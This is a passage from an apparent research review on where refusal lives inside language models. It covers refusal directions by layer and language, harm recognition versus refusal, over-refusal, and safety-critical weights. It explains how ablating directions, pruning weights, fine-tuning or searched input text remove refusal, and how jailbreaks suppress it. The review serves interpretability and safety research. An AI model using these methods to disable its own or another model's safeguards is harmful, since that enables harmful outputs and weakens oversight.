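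Still, the rotated direction may not be the second model's own refusal direction. In three models, rotated directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to the second model's candidates gave $T$ between 0.90 and 1.20. In three others, rotated directions with a similarity above 0.9 gave only 0.59 to 0.79. If the two directions were the same, a closer match should have given a higher $T$.

The fit may also depend heavily on the chat template, which supplied about half of the activation pairs. When Chang and colleagues left those pairs out, the match for models from the first pretraining run fell from above 0.9 to between 0.12 and 0.30. The experiment shows that a rotation can transfer a usable direction from one run to another, but the structure the runs share could lie mostly in how the models process a few fixed tokens.

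### Removing refusal and predicting it

The best layer for removing refusal is not necessarily the best for predicting it. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of models from different pretraining runs to test whether the model with the larger component along its refusal direction on a given prompt was also more likely to refuse. Across 72 pairs, the correlation was 0.31 at the fixed position in layer 11 and 0.58 at the last token in layer 13.

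The sweep could not have chosen layer 13, because the filters exclude it. In eight of the twelve models, it chose one of the first two template tokens, where this correlation stayed below 0.3 at every layer. Removing a direction from those tokens stopped most refusals, but its strength there does little to explain why one model refuses a prompt that another answers. A monitor that reads activations and an attack that changes them may therefore work best at different layers of the same model.

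### The same model in other languages

The language of a request could also affect the choice of layer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* repeated the sweep on three models, using prompts translated into 13 languages besides English. It then compared the directions from different languages at each layer.

They were most alike near layer 12 of 32 in Llama-3.1 8B, layers 15 to 19 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B, and layers 19 to 23 of 42 in Gemma 2 9B. (One passage in the paper's appendix gives the Qwen range as 15 to 29, which can't be right for a model with 28 layers.) The sweeps also selected directions from roughly these layers. So the best layer seems to depend less on the language than on the model.

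Removing a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also usually raised compliance to around 90% or more in the other languages. The prompts were translations of one another, so the directions may also share features of the original prompt sets that are unrelated to refusal. But if they shared only those features, removing a direction computed in one language would not have stopped refusals in the others.

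Yoruba was the exception, as directions computed from it worked poorly in most other languages. Before any intervention, Llama-3.1 8B answered 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 2% in English. Because the model refused so few requests in Yoruba, the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts probably contained little refusal signal.

A small control in the same study shows that a layer number alone doesn't identify a direction. Removing the selected direction from Llama-3.1 8B cut refusals from 99% to 2%. Removing another candidate, from layer 12 but a different template token, left the refusal rate at 100%, even though directions from different languages agreed most at that layer.

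### Models that reason before answering

In an ordinary chat model, the template tokens at the end of the prompt are the last positions where the model can compute whether to refuse before its reply starts. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, which can run to hundreds of tokens, and it may compute whether to refuse at any point in it.

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested how much the chain of thought affects refusal in four open models. They generated several chains for each prompt and several answers for each chain, then scored how fully each answer complied, from 0 for a refusal to 1 for a detailed harmful answer. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fixing the chain roughly halved the average spread of scores for a prompt, from 0.21 to 0.11. In gpt-oss-20b, the spread fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain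 once the chain was written. The prompt alone therefore did not always determine whether the model would refuse.

They then computed refusal directions separately from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and from all the tokens of the chain of thought. They compared cases that the model consistently refused with cases that it consistently answered, rather than harmful prompts with harmless ones. They removed each direction at every layer and chose the source layer whose direction worked best while keeping the output coherent. The scores below are averages over 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse.

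| Model | Best layer, end of prompt | Score | Best layer, chain of thought | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 15 | 0.29 | 23 | 0.89 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17 | 0.82 | 21 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 0.60 | 23 | 0.50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 15 | 0.56 | 19 | 0.52 |

The best layer for the chain of thought was four to eight layers later in every model. In the 32-layer DeepSeek Llama model, it moved from 47% to 72% relative depth. Yamaguchi and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that a chain of thought often says outright that a request is illegal or forbidden. The contrast would then reflect the wording of the reasoning as well as the decision, and later layers may carry more information about wording.

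Directions from later layers weren't consistently more effective. The chain-of-thought direction worked much better than the end-of-prompt direction in the DeepSeek Llama model but slightly worse in the other three. The comparison for gpt-oss-20b is distorted because 40% of its outputs never finished after the end-of-prompt ablation. Yamaguchi and colleagues scored those as 0, though nearly all the finished outputs scored highly. They also chose the layers using a small part of the test set, so the scores may be somewhat too high.

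The two directions had little in common at most layers. Each could reduce refusal, so a sweep confined to the end of the prompt would have missed the chain-of-thought direction. Both had more side effects than in ordinary chat models. Removing the chain-of-thought direction usually lowered scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5% to 30% of their original value. The same method had barely affected the capability scores of the chat models that Arditi and colleagues tested.

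## Do different layers detect harm and produce refusal?

Refusal directions computed at different layers may represent different things. Arditi and colleagues described what their direction does but did not say what it represents. One popular hypothesis is that some layers detect that a request is harmful and later layers turn that detection into a refusal. Zhang and Sun (2026) argue in *Differentiated Directional Intervention* that a single refusal direction mixes these two processes.

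If the model used one direction both to detect harm and to produce refusal, a change that made it treat a request as more harmful would always make it more likely to refuse. If detection and refusal are separate, researchers should be able to change one without the other. Evidence that they are separate doesn't show whether they happen at different depths, or which layers are responsible for each.

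### Harm at one token, refusal at another

The best-known evidence for a separation between detecting harm and refusing is *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last template token before the reply. Both tokens can attend to the whole request.

At each token, they located two reference clusters, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked where the model's mistakes fell.

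| The model's mistake | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| Answered a harmful request | Refused harmful requests | Answered harmless requests |
| Refused a harmless request | Answered harmless requests | Refused harmful requests |

So the activations grouped by harmfulness at the first token and by the model's behaviour at the second.

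The difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request gives a "harmfulness direction". In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests makes the model refuse them, as adding the refusal direction does, so we can't use refusal rates to distinguish the two directions.

To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues prompted the model to answer "Certainly" if a request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the output was "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed it to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". They concluded that the harmfulness direction changes the model's judgement of harm, while the refusal direction mostly triggers refusal without changing that judgement.

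A reader of Zhao and colleagues' summary objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing to answer it. The researchers replied that the "refusal direction" is named for its function, and that it may work in a shallow way by eliciting words that mean refusal.

That reply weakens the result for the refusal direction, but not the one for the harmfulness direction. If the refusal direction favours the word "No", it could hide a change in the model's judgement on harmless requests, where "No" is already the answer. An example in their slides supports this reading, because adding the refusal direction to a plainly harmful request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The harmfulness direction produced "Certainly", which a push towards words of refusal can't explain.

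Chang and colleagues found a different problem when they computed a harm direction at the last token of the request in small models from 75 pretraining runs. In 71 of the runs, a prompt's component along this direction depended largely on what that last token was. If one set of prompts tends to end in a full stop and the other doesn't, the difference in means will include the effect of the full stop. After they corrected for the ending, the component still correlated at 0.74 between models trained on the same data, so it reflected more than punctuation. The problem may not affect the larger models that Zhao and colleagues studied, but it makes the clusters at that token weaker evidence than the steering result.

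This separation is between tokens, so it gives little evidence about layers. A judgement formed at the end of the request can reach the template token only through attention, so if the request token recognises harm at layer 12, that can't influence the template token before layer 12's attention. This order fits the two-stage hypothesis, but the template token can also attend directly to the request's words, so the model might compute harm a second time at the template token.

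Jailbreaks can also separate the two signals. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal strong, and Kwon found that harm was still readable when prefilled words had stopped the model from refusing. A detector built on the harmfulness signal in Qwen2 caught 75% of persuasion jailbreaks, while Llama Guard 3 caught 17.8%. *HARC* (2026) also treats harmfulness and refusal as separable directions, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the reply begins. The two accounts may describe different jailbreaks.

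A model may learn to recognise harm before it learns to refuse. The exploratory post *harmfulness directions in olmo* extracted harmfulness directions from successive training checkpoints of an open model. Directions from late in pretraining, before any safety training, already steered the finished chat model modestly, though directions from later checkpoints steered it much more effectively.

### Raising recognition with refusal switched off

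Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing without Acting*, tried to separate the harm-detection signal from the refusal signal by disabling the attention heads that refusal depends on most. They computed a "recognition" direction from the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts with those heads disabled. They based an "execution" direction on what disabling the heads removed on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones.

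They then added the recognition direction to 100 prompts that could be read as harmless or harmful, and the execution direction to harmless requests from Alpaca.

| Model | Ambiguous prompts read as harmful | Share of those refused | Harmless requests refused after adding execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 9.5% | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 74% | 93.2% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 96% | 93.8% | 18% |

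When Llama recognised a prompt as harmful, it usually wrote a dark reply with a warning instead of refusing. Mistral and Qwen nearly always refused prompts they recognised as harmful. We would expect this if recognition and refusal were separate steps, with the first triggering the second, but also if a single mechanism did both. Only the Llama result is therefore evidence against a single mechanism.

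A further test kept the refusal heads disabled and added the recognition direction at up to 20 times its initial strength. The replies became more explicit, but the model never refused. This shows that recognition can't restore refusal without those heads. The result is partly expected, since Wu and colleagues chose the heads for their importance to refusal.

They also compared the two directions at each layer and found that their cosine similarity was about −0.9 in early layers and close to that of two random directions in deep layers. They interpret this as a reflex in which recognition and refusal are linked in early layers and become independent in deeper ones.

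There is a simpler possibility. Let $D_{\text{on}}$ be the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the normal model, and $D_{\text{off}}$ the same difference with the heads disabled. Their two directions are then approximately

$$v_{\text{recognition}} \propto D_{\text{off}}, \qquad v_{\text{execution}} \propto D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}$$

The second formula subtracts the first, which tends to make the similarity negative. If $D_{\text{on}}$ were (1, 1) and $D_{\text{off}}$ were (3, 1), the execution direction would be (−2, 0) and the similarity would be −0.95, regardless of how the model used either signal. The trend with depth could therefore reflect a change in the relative sizes of the two differences. A control with randomly chosen heads would show how much of the trend comes from this subtraction.

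### Two kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, a November 2026 study by Janhavi Khindkar and Nataliia Povarova, gives the most direct comparison of layers. Its two components correspond to two subjects that Gemma 2 9B refuses to discuss, not to detection and refusal. One separates harmful requests from neutral factual questions, and the other separates questions about the model itself, such as what its system prompt says, from the same neutral questions.

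At layer 20 of 42, the two components are about 75 degrees apart. The usual difference-in-means refusal direction has a cosine similarity of 0.68 with the harmful component and 0.24 with the self-reference component, so it overlaps much more with the harmful one.

Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder to find the 250 features most associated with each component, harmful and self-reference, and removed each set separately at layer 20. Removing the harmful set cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 55% and left refusals of self-reference questions at 100%. Removing the self-reference set cut refusals of self-reference questions to 35% and left refusals of harmful requests at 95%. Removing random features changed nothing.

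The removal was repeated at layers 9 and 31, and a language model scored compliance from 0 to 5. The table shows the average increase in this score.

| Layer | Harmful features removed, harmful requests | Self-reference features removed, self-reference questions | Harmful features removed, self-reference questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | +0.35 | – |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.20 | +0.05 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.20 | +0.65 |

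The harmful component's effect at layer 20 is well supported, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.30 to 1.50. There is much less support for the claim that the self-reference component acts from layer 9. Its effect at layer 20 may be zero, since the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.55, and the effect at layer 9 is only slightly larger. With 10 to 20 test prompts per category, a few replies could account for it.

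Khindkar and Povarova considered whether Gemma has two separate circuits for refusal or two detectors that feed one shared refusal mechanism. They favour separate circuits because the components have different layer profiles. But two detectors could finish processing at different depths and still feed the same mechanism. At layer 31, removing the harmful features also affected self-reference questions, which fits a shared late stage at least as well as separate circuits.

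The features give some evidence of a progression from content to wording. Those most associated with harmful requests concern step-by-step guides, do-it-yourself projects and chemical reactions at layer 9, and apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. The layer 9 features may partly reflect the choice of prompts, because the harmful prompts mostly ask for instructions and the neutral ones for facts.

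Layer 31 isn't the only layer that affects wording. Adding the harmful direction at layer 20 to self-reference questions didn't stop the model from refusing, but it changed the stated reason from being a language model to the harm the information could cause. The rate of words and phrases from a list of safety language rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, while random directions gave at most 2.16. The list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the increase comes from more formulaic refusals.

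When the researchers instead set the harmful features to their usual level on 50 neutral questions, the model refused eight and called learning Spanish "potentially dangerous". So the same features at layer 20 affect both whether Gemma refuses and what it says when it does. This makes it hard to say that one layer recognises harm and another produces refusals. The study tested only three of the 42 layers, and the features it removed may not correspond to a single function.

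### Prompts that only look harmful

A request to kill a frozen computer program is harmless but contains an alarming word. Researchers call refusing such requests over-refusal. These prompts are useful here because they separate real harm from the appearance of it.

Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, plotted activations from Llama-2 7B at the last token. At layer 13, harmful prompts and harmless ones that look risky formed visibly separate groups. In deeper layers, the groups increasingly overlapped. Chen and colleagues suggest that this overlap makes it harder for the model to keep a clear boundary between the two kinds of prompt.

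The pattern resembles early recognition followed by a shared refusal, but a two-dimensional plot is weak evidence of overlap. The plot uses principal component analysis and shows only the two directions along which activations vary most. In a similar plot of the last layer of Llama 3 8B, those two directions contained 47% of the variation. Two groups that overlap in such a plot can still be easy to separate along the directions it leaves out.

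That second plot comes from *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which seems at first to contradict the layer 13 result. They trained classifiers on the activations of 100 malicious and 100 ordinary harmless prompts at every layer of three models. The classifiers then gave 100 harmless prompts that tend to cause over-refusal much the same labels as the malicious ones. Zhang and colleagues concluded that models can't effectively distinguish over-refusal prompts from malicious ones.

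The classifiers' errors don't show that. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation measures alarming vocabulary and the second measures harmful intent. Ordinary harmless prompts are at (0, 0), malicious ones at (4, 1), and harmless prompts with alarming words at (4, 0). A classifier trained on the first two groups will rely mostly on vocabulary, which differs more between them, and will label (4, 0) malicious, even though the second coordinate separates it from (4, 1). A fair test would train a classifier to distinguish malicious prompts from harmless ones that look risky.

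The choice of token also matters. Both studies read the last token of the input, where, according to Zhao and colleagues, activations group by the model's behaviour. If the model is about to refuse both kinds of prompt, their activations should look alike there in late layers. Activations at the end of the request may still distinguish the harmless prompts, since Zhao and colleagues found that wrongly refused prompts grouped with harmless ones at that position. Over-refusal would then be a failure to act on that distinction.

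### How many directions does refusal use?

Separating harm from refusal already suggests more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues found many more in a different sense. They used gradient descent to look for a whole region of directions in which every one controls refusal. The region is a cone, which consists of every combination of some basis directions with weights that are not negative:

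$$\mathcal{R}_N = \Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

With the basis directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. It contains (3, 4) but not (3, −4).

Suppose a harmful request produces the activation (3, 3), a harmless one produces (0, 0), and the model refuses if the coordinates add up to 4 or more. Removing the direction (1, 0) from the harmful request's activation leaves (0, 3), which adds up to 3, so the model complies. Removing (0, 1) or any direction between the two also makes it comply. Adding 4 units along any of these directions to the harmless request's activation makes the model refuse. These directions form a cone, and every direction in it controls refusal. Removing (1, −1), which lies outside the cone, changes nothing because the activation has no component along it.

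Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked badly, especially in small models. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more dimensions (5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest).

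These results show that more than one direction works, but not that the model has several refusal mechanisms. The toy model has a two-dimensional cone, yet its decision depends on a single quantity, the sum of the coordinates. Each direction in the cone works because it overlaps with that sum.

Wollschläger and colleagues recognised that directions at right angles can still depend on each other. In Gemma 2 2B, removing a direction at right angles to the difference in means also weakened the difference-in-means signal in later layers. They therefore defined a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ meet it if, at every layer $l$,

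$$\cos\big(x^{(l)}, \lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\mu}, \lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)}, \mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{\text{without }\lambda}, \mu\big)$$

The standard is that removing either direction throughout the model leaves the other as strongly present as before. A search found several directions that came close to meeting it, though removing each new one tended to stop fewer refusals. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the directions together worked better with each one added, and removing four or more worked better than removing the difference-in-means direction.

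This is good evidence that refusal has several partly independent inputs, but it is less clear whether it has several mechanisms that are separate from start to finish. In the toy model, both coordinates feed the same sum, even though removing one leaves the other unchanged and removing both has a larger effect than removing one. Wollschläger and colleagues also trained all their directions on the same target replies, which they note may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

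Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, arrived at a more hierarchical picture using a different measurement. They gave Llama 3.1 8B extra training to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a linear map from its activations before the training to those afterwards. They split the change at each layer into perpendicular directions, ordered by size, to see how many directions the training had altered.

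The count, called the effective rank, is the smallest number of directions that together account for a chosen share of the change. Let $s_1, s_2, \dots, s_n$ be the sizes of the change along the $n$ directions, from largest to smallest. The first $r$ directions account for the share

$$\frac{s_1^2 + \dots + s_r^2}{s_1^2 + \dots + s_n^2}$$

If the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, the squares are 9, 1 and 1. The first direction accounts for 82% of their total, so the effective rank is 1 at a threshold of 80% and 2 at a threshold of 90%.

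With training on example conversations, the effective rank was 1 in the first ten layers and peaked around layer 20. Removing the largest direction at layer 25 left the retrained model unable to refuse. Smaller directions had narrower roles. Removing the sixth-largest at layer 14 stopped the model from refusing jailbreaks that set up an imaginary scene and ask for a cheerful opening, but the model still refused other kinds.

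Pan and colleagues also used the largest direction to predict whether the model would refuse. Accuracy levelled off after layer 15 while the predictions kept growing more confident, which looks like a decision that later layers amplify. The test can't show whether the direction tracked harm or refusal, though, because the retrained model correctly refused or answered about 90% of the time, which made the harmful prompts and the refused prompts nearly the same set.

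The two studies disagree about dimension partly because they counted different things. Wollschläger and colleagues counted directions that can be changed to control refusal. Pan and colleagues counted directions that were changed by one round of extra training in a model its developer had already trained to refuse. The two numbers don't have to match, and neither is the number of mechanisms.

### What a sweep of single directions can miss

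A standard sweep tests one difference in means for each layer and token. If several directions matter, this average depends on the mixture of prompts. Suppose half of the harmful prompts produce (4, 0) at some layer and the other half produce (0, 4), while harmless prompts produce (0, 0). The difference in means is (2, 2). Removing that direction from (4, 0) leaves (2, −2), so half of the original signal survives. At a layer where every harmful prompt produced (4, 0), the same method would remove the whole signal. The second layer would get a better score because one vector can summarise refusal there, even though the signal is equally strong at both layers.

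*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* shows how much a refusal direction can depend on the prompts used to find it. Its 11 directions in Gemma 2 9B, each from a different set of refusals, typically had pairwise cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. The table shows how many prompts the model stopped refusing when the researchers removed one direction.

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
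|---|---|---|---|
| From a single set of refusals (range) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0–14.1% |
| From a mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

The mixture did best in every model. The low figures for single sets are hard to reconcile with the study's report that removing its general safety direction suppressed most safety refusals, so the exact figures may be unreliable. Even so, a layer could score poorly in a sweep because the sweep used only one kind of harmful prompt.

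When added at high strength, however, almost any of the 11 directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The refusals differed mainly in phrasing. The toy model with the threshold of 4 behaves the same way, since a large enough push along either axis causes refusal. Successful addition is therefore weak evidence of how many directions the model normally uses.

Testing more layers may not solve the problem. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers at once worked no better than removing one, whereas removing several of their independent directions did work better. This suggests that the difference-in-means directions at different layers mostly capture the same part of refusal. The same study's gradient search can also work at layers where the difference-in-means direction has too many side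 effects to pass the filters, so a layer that fails the standard sweep may still contain a usable direction.

### Being readable and being used

Many claims about which layer detects harm rest on classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts using a layer's activations. Even if a classifier can do this at layer 10, the model may not detect harm at that layer or use the result there.

The classifier may have learned nothing general. Khindkar and Povarova fitted a classifier for each component to 20 prompts in a space of 3,584 dimensions. With so few points in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even when the labels are random. The researchers acknowledge this and base their conclusions on interventions. Testing a classifier on new prompts guards against this problem, but the classifier could still be relying on an incidental feature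 that separates the groups in both sets of prompts, such as the final punctuation mark.

Even when a classifier detects harm at a layer, the model may not need that information there. If the model recognises harm at layer 10, a classifier may still detect it at layer 20, even if layer 20 does nothing with it. The harmful features at layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B distinguished harmful prompts from neutral ones, but when researchers removed them, 95% of replies were still outright refusals and the rest became deflections. Later layers may have recomputed the missing information, or the features may have represented instructions and chemistry rather than harm.

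Interventions test more directly whether a model uses a direction. Adding a direction shows that later layers can respond to it, but the model might never produce that direction in response to real text. Wollschläger and colleagues checked whether input text can affect one of their independent directions in Gemma 2 2B by searching for text that would reduce it. The text they found did reduce it and broke refusal on 36% of prompts, about as many as removing the direction itself.

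Models that skip layers to save computation provide the clearest evidence that a model may not refuse even when harmful intent is readable in its layers. *SafeDepth* (Li and Harris, 2026) studied versions of Llama 3 8B that select which layers to run for each token. On WildJailbreak, a set of harmful prompts, the full model gave harmful replies 8.33% of the time, compared with 41.67% for a version that could skip only layers 17 to 32. Harmful intent was already readable at intermediate layers, but running or skipping a single later layer could change whether the reply was safe.

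Later layers therefore affect what happens after harm becomes readable, but they aren't necessarily where the model produces refusal. When Li and Harris restored skipped layers one at a time, some made replies safer and others made them less safe. Skipping layers also reduced false refusals on harmless WildJailbreak prompts from 21.88% to 5.47%, but increased them from 4.4% to 12% on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look risky. If the later layers simply turned recognised harm into refusal, skipping them should have reduced refusals on both sets.

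## Which weights store what safety training taught?

Arditi and colleagues stopped Llama-3 8B from refusing by subtracting a vector from its activations at layer 12, without changing any weights. Most of the experiments described so far also changed only activations. Finding which weights store the effects of safety training requires experiments on the weights themselves.

The most direct experiment needs two copies of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. Researchers choose a set $S$ of weights and build a hybrid:

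$$\theta_i^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases}\theta_i^{\text{after}} & \text{if } i \in S\\ \theta_i^{\text{before}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the hybrid refuses, the changes in $S$ are enough to make the earlier model refuse. The reverse experiment starts from the safety-trained model and resets or deletes the weights in $S$ to test whether refusal depends on them.

The two experiments can give different results, and both can miss weights that matter. Suppose that safety training taught each of the toy model's three layers to write its 2 units along the refusal direction, and that untrained layers write nothing.

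| Total needed for refusal | One trained layer moved into the untrained model | Two trained layers moved | One layer reset in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2, complies | 4, refuses | 4, refuses |
| 5 | 2, complies | 4, complies | 4, complies |

Safety training stored an equal share of what it taught in every layer, but moving one layer alone never restores refusal. When the threshold is 3, resetting one layer doesn't remove refusal either. Someone who ran both tests on single layers would wrongly conclude that no layer had stored anything.

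### Early searches in finished models

The first claims about where safety behaviour is stored came from studies of finished chat models that did not compare them with the same models before safety training. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2024) reported that a small set of consecutive layers in the middle of a model is crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones.

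The method first compared each layer's activations on harmful and ordinary prompts by cosine similarity to find where the two sets began to diverge. It then scaled candidate layers and used the change in over-refusal to set the first and last layers of the range. The comparison shows only where the difference becomes detectable. Scaling intervenes on the layers, but it changes everything a layer does, so a shift in over-refusal doesn't show that the layer is specialised for safety.

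The result has also been hard to reproduce. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, followed the original implementation but could not identify safety layers in any of four models, including Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for individual weights instead of layers. They scored each weight in Llama-2 7B and 13B by how much the model's refusals seemed to depend on it:

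$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

Here $D$ is a set of harmful requests with refusals as replies, and the loss $\mathcal{L}(x)$ measures how poorly the model predicts the reply. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero.

Deleting the highest-scoring weights removed refusal, but it also cut the 7B model's average accuracy on seven ordinary tests from 58% to about 35%, roughly what guessing would give. A model has to understand a request before it can refuse it, so many of the weights that matter for refusal matter for everything else. Wei and colleagues therefore computed a second set of scores on harmless instructions and kept only the difference:

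$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{safety}}(q) - S^{\text{utility}}(p)$$

The set contains the top $q$% of weights for safety, minus any that are also in the top $p$% for ordinary use. Deleting such a set, less than 3% of all weights, brought attack success close to 100% while accuracy stayed above 50%. The success rates come from phrase matching, so they may include some broken replies, but accuracy above 50% rules out a complete collapse of the model.

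The method behind the 3% figure picked the top $q$% of weights within each row of each weight matrix, which spread the initial selection over the whole model. The selected weights are sparse but not concentrated in a few layers, and the method could hardly have found otherwise. The figure therefore doesn't show that safety sits in one small place, although it is often read that way. The method also identifies only the weights the finished model needs in order to refuse, and some of them may have had the same values before safety training.

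Wei and colleagues also illustrate the difference between detecting a signal in part of a model and finding its source. They trained a classifier on each of Llama-2 7B's 1,024 attention heads, and more than half of the classifiers distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy. But for the same loss of accuracy on ordinary tests, deleting the heads with the most accurate classifiers removed refusal less effectively than deleting the isolated weights.

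Wei and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on harmless instructions, which can weaken refusal as a side effect, while freezing the weights most relevant to safety. After 100 examples, attack success was 94% with nothing frozen and 89% with two-thirds of the weights frozen. So training could remove refusal without changing the weights most important to it. They suggest that the extra training creates new routes around the old mechanism.

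### Do different prompts find the same weights?

If safety training stored refusal in a definite set of weights, different collections of harmful prompts should lead to the same set. Li and colleagues tested this with ten collections per method, including the weight scores above and a method that scores whole rows and columns of weight matrices. They measured the overlap of the ten resulting sets as the number of weights in all ten divided by the number in at least one:

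$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|S_0 \cap S_1 \cap \dots \cap S_9|}{|S_0 \cup S_1 \cup \dots \cup S_9|}$$

For the methods that score a chat model's own weights, the overlap was between 0.28 and 0.72. Removing the weights that also matter for ordinary use lowered it to between 0.14 and 0.37. The paper concludes that current methods fail to identify a stable safety region.

These numbers understate how similar the sets are, because a ten-way overlap can be low even when the sets are nearly the same. Suppose each set contains 100 weights, of which 90 are common to all ten sets and 10 belong to that set alone. The ten sets together contain 190 different weights, so the overlap is only 90/190, or 0.47. Under the same pattern, an overlap of 0.17 means that about two-thirds of each set is common to all ten. Ten random selections of 1% of the weights would have almost no weights common to all ten.

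So the methods do find some weights consistently. The sharp fall after the subtraction is the more damaging result, because it suggests that the model uses many of those weights for all kinds of text.

The location of safety-critical weights may also depend on the kind of model. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in ordinary models, many of these weights were in the value matrices, which determine what information attention moves between tokens, and in the MLPs of the middle layers. In mixture-of-experts models, which have several alternative MLPs in a layer and use only some of them for each token, the critical weights were in the MLPs of late layers.

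### Moving weights between models

*Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, August 2026) reports the hybrid experiment on two pairs of models. The first pair is a 28-layer, Qwen-based DeepSeek model and RealSafe-R1-7B, a version of that model with safety training on about 15,000 examples. The second is the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B and a version of it trained on a public safety dataset.

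For each test set, they kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its partner answered. They then copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its partner and counted refusals, reading every reply themselves.

| Weights moved | Qwen pair: TwinPrompt | Qwen pair: SGXSTest | Qwen pair: AdvBench | Llama pair: TwinPrompt | Llama pair: SGXSTest | Llama pair: AdvBench |
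|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attention | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All MLPs | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| First half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First five layers | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle five layers | 8 | 2 | 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Last five layers | 4 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Moving the MLPs restored far more refusal than moving attention in every column. On TwinPrompt in the Qwen pair, for example, moving the MLPs gave 19 refusals and moving attention gave 5. A larger test on that pair, with 100 prompts, gave 61 and 8. This is good evidence that most of the transferable change is in the MLPs, and it agrees with Tan's finding that MLPs write most of the refusal signal in Gemma 2B.

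This is weaker evidence that MLP weights are specially suited to storing refusal, because the MLPs in the Qwen models contain about seven times as many weights as attention does. A block of four MLP layers is therefore about the size of all the attention in the model. Moving one such block restored between 4 and 13 refusals in the 100-prompt test, and moving all the attention restored 8, so attention did about as well per weight.

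Some of those refusals may not come from the transplant. Zong and colleagues generated replies with random sampling, so the recipient might refuse a few of the selected prompts on a second try even without new weights. In the 100-prompt test, transplanting attention, the first five layers, the middle five or the last five gave 8 refusals each time. Four such different transplants would be unlikely to match if each had a sizeable effect, so many of the 8 could be refusals that the recipient would have given anyway. Sampling the unmodified recipient again on the same prompts would show how often this happens.

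In the same test, moving the MLPs transferred unnecessary refusals along with useful ones. The recipient refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, chosen because the safety-trained model refused them and the recipient originally didn't. No other component or range of layers in the comparison transferred more than 7 of these refusals.

For the Llama pair, the transplant may not isolate the effect of safety training. Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained version as a fine-tune of the instruct model, but name the recipient only as Llama 3.1 8B. If the recipient was the pretrained base model, the two models differ by Meta's chat training as well as the later safety training.

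### The case for layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and ran a greedy search. They moved each block alone, kept the one that restored the most refusals, and then kept adding whichever remaining block helped most until they had moved them all. They ran one search for each combination of two model pairs and three test sets, and all six searches chose layers 8 to 11 first.

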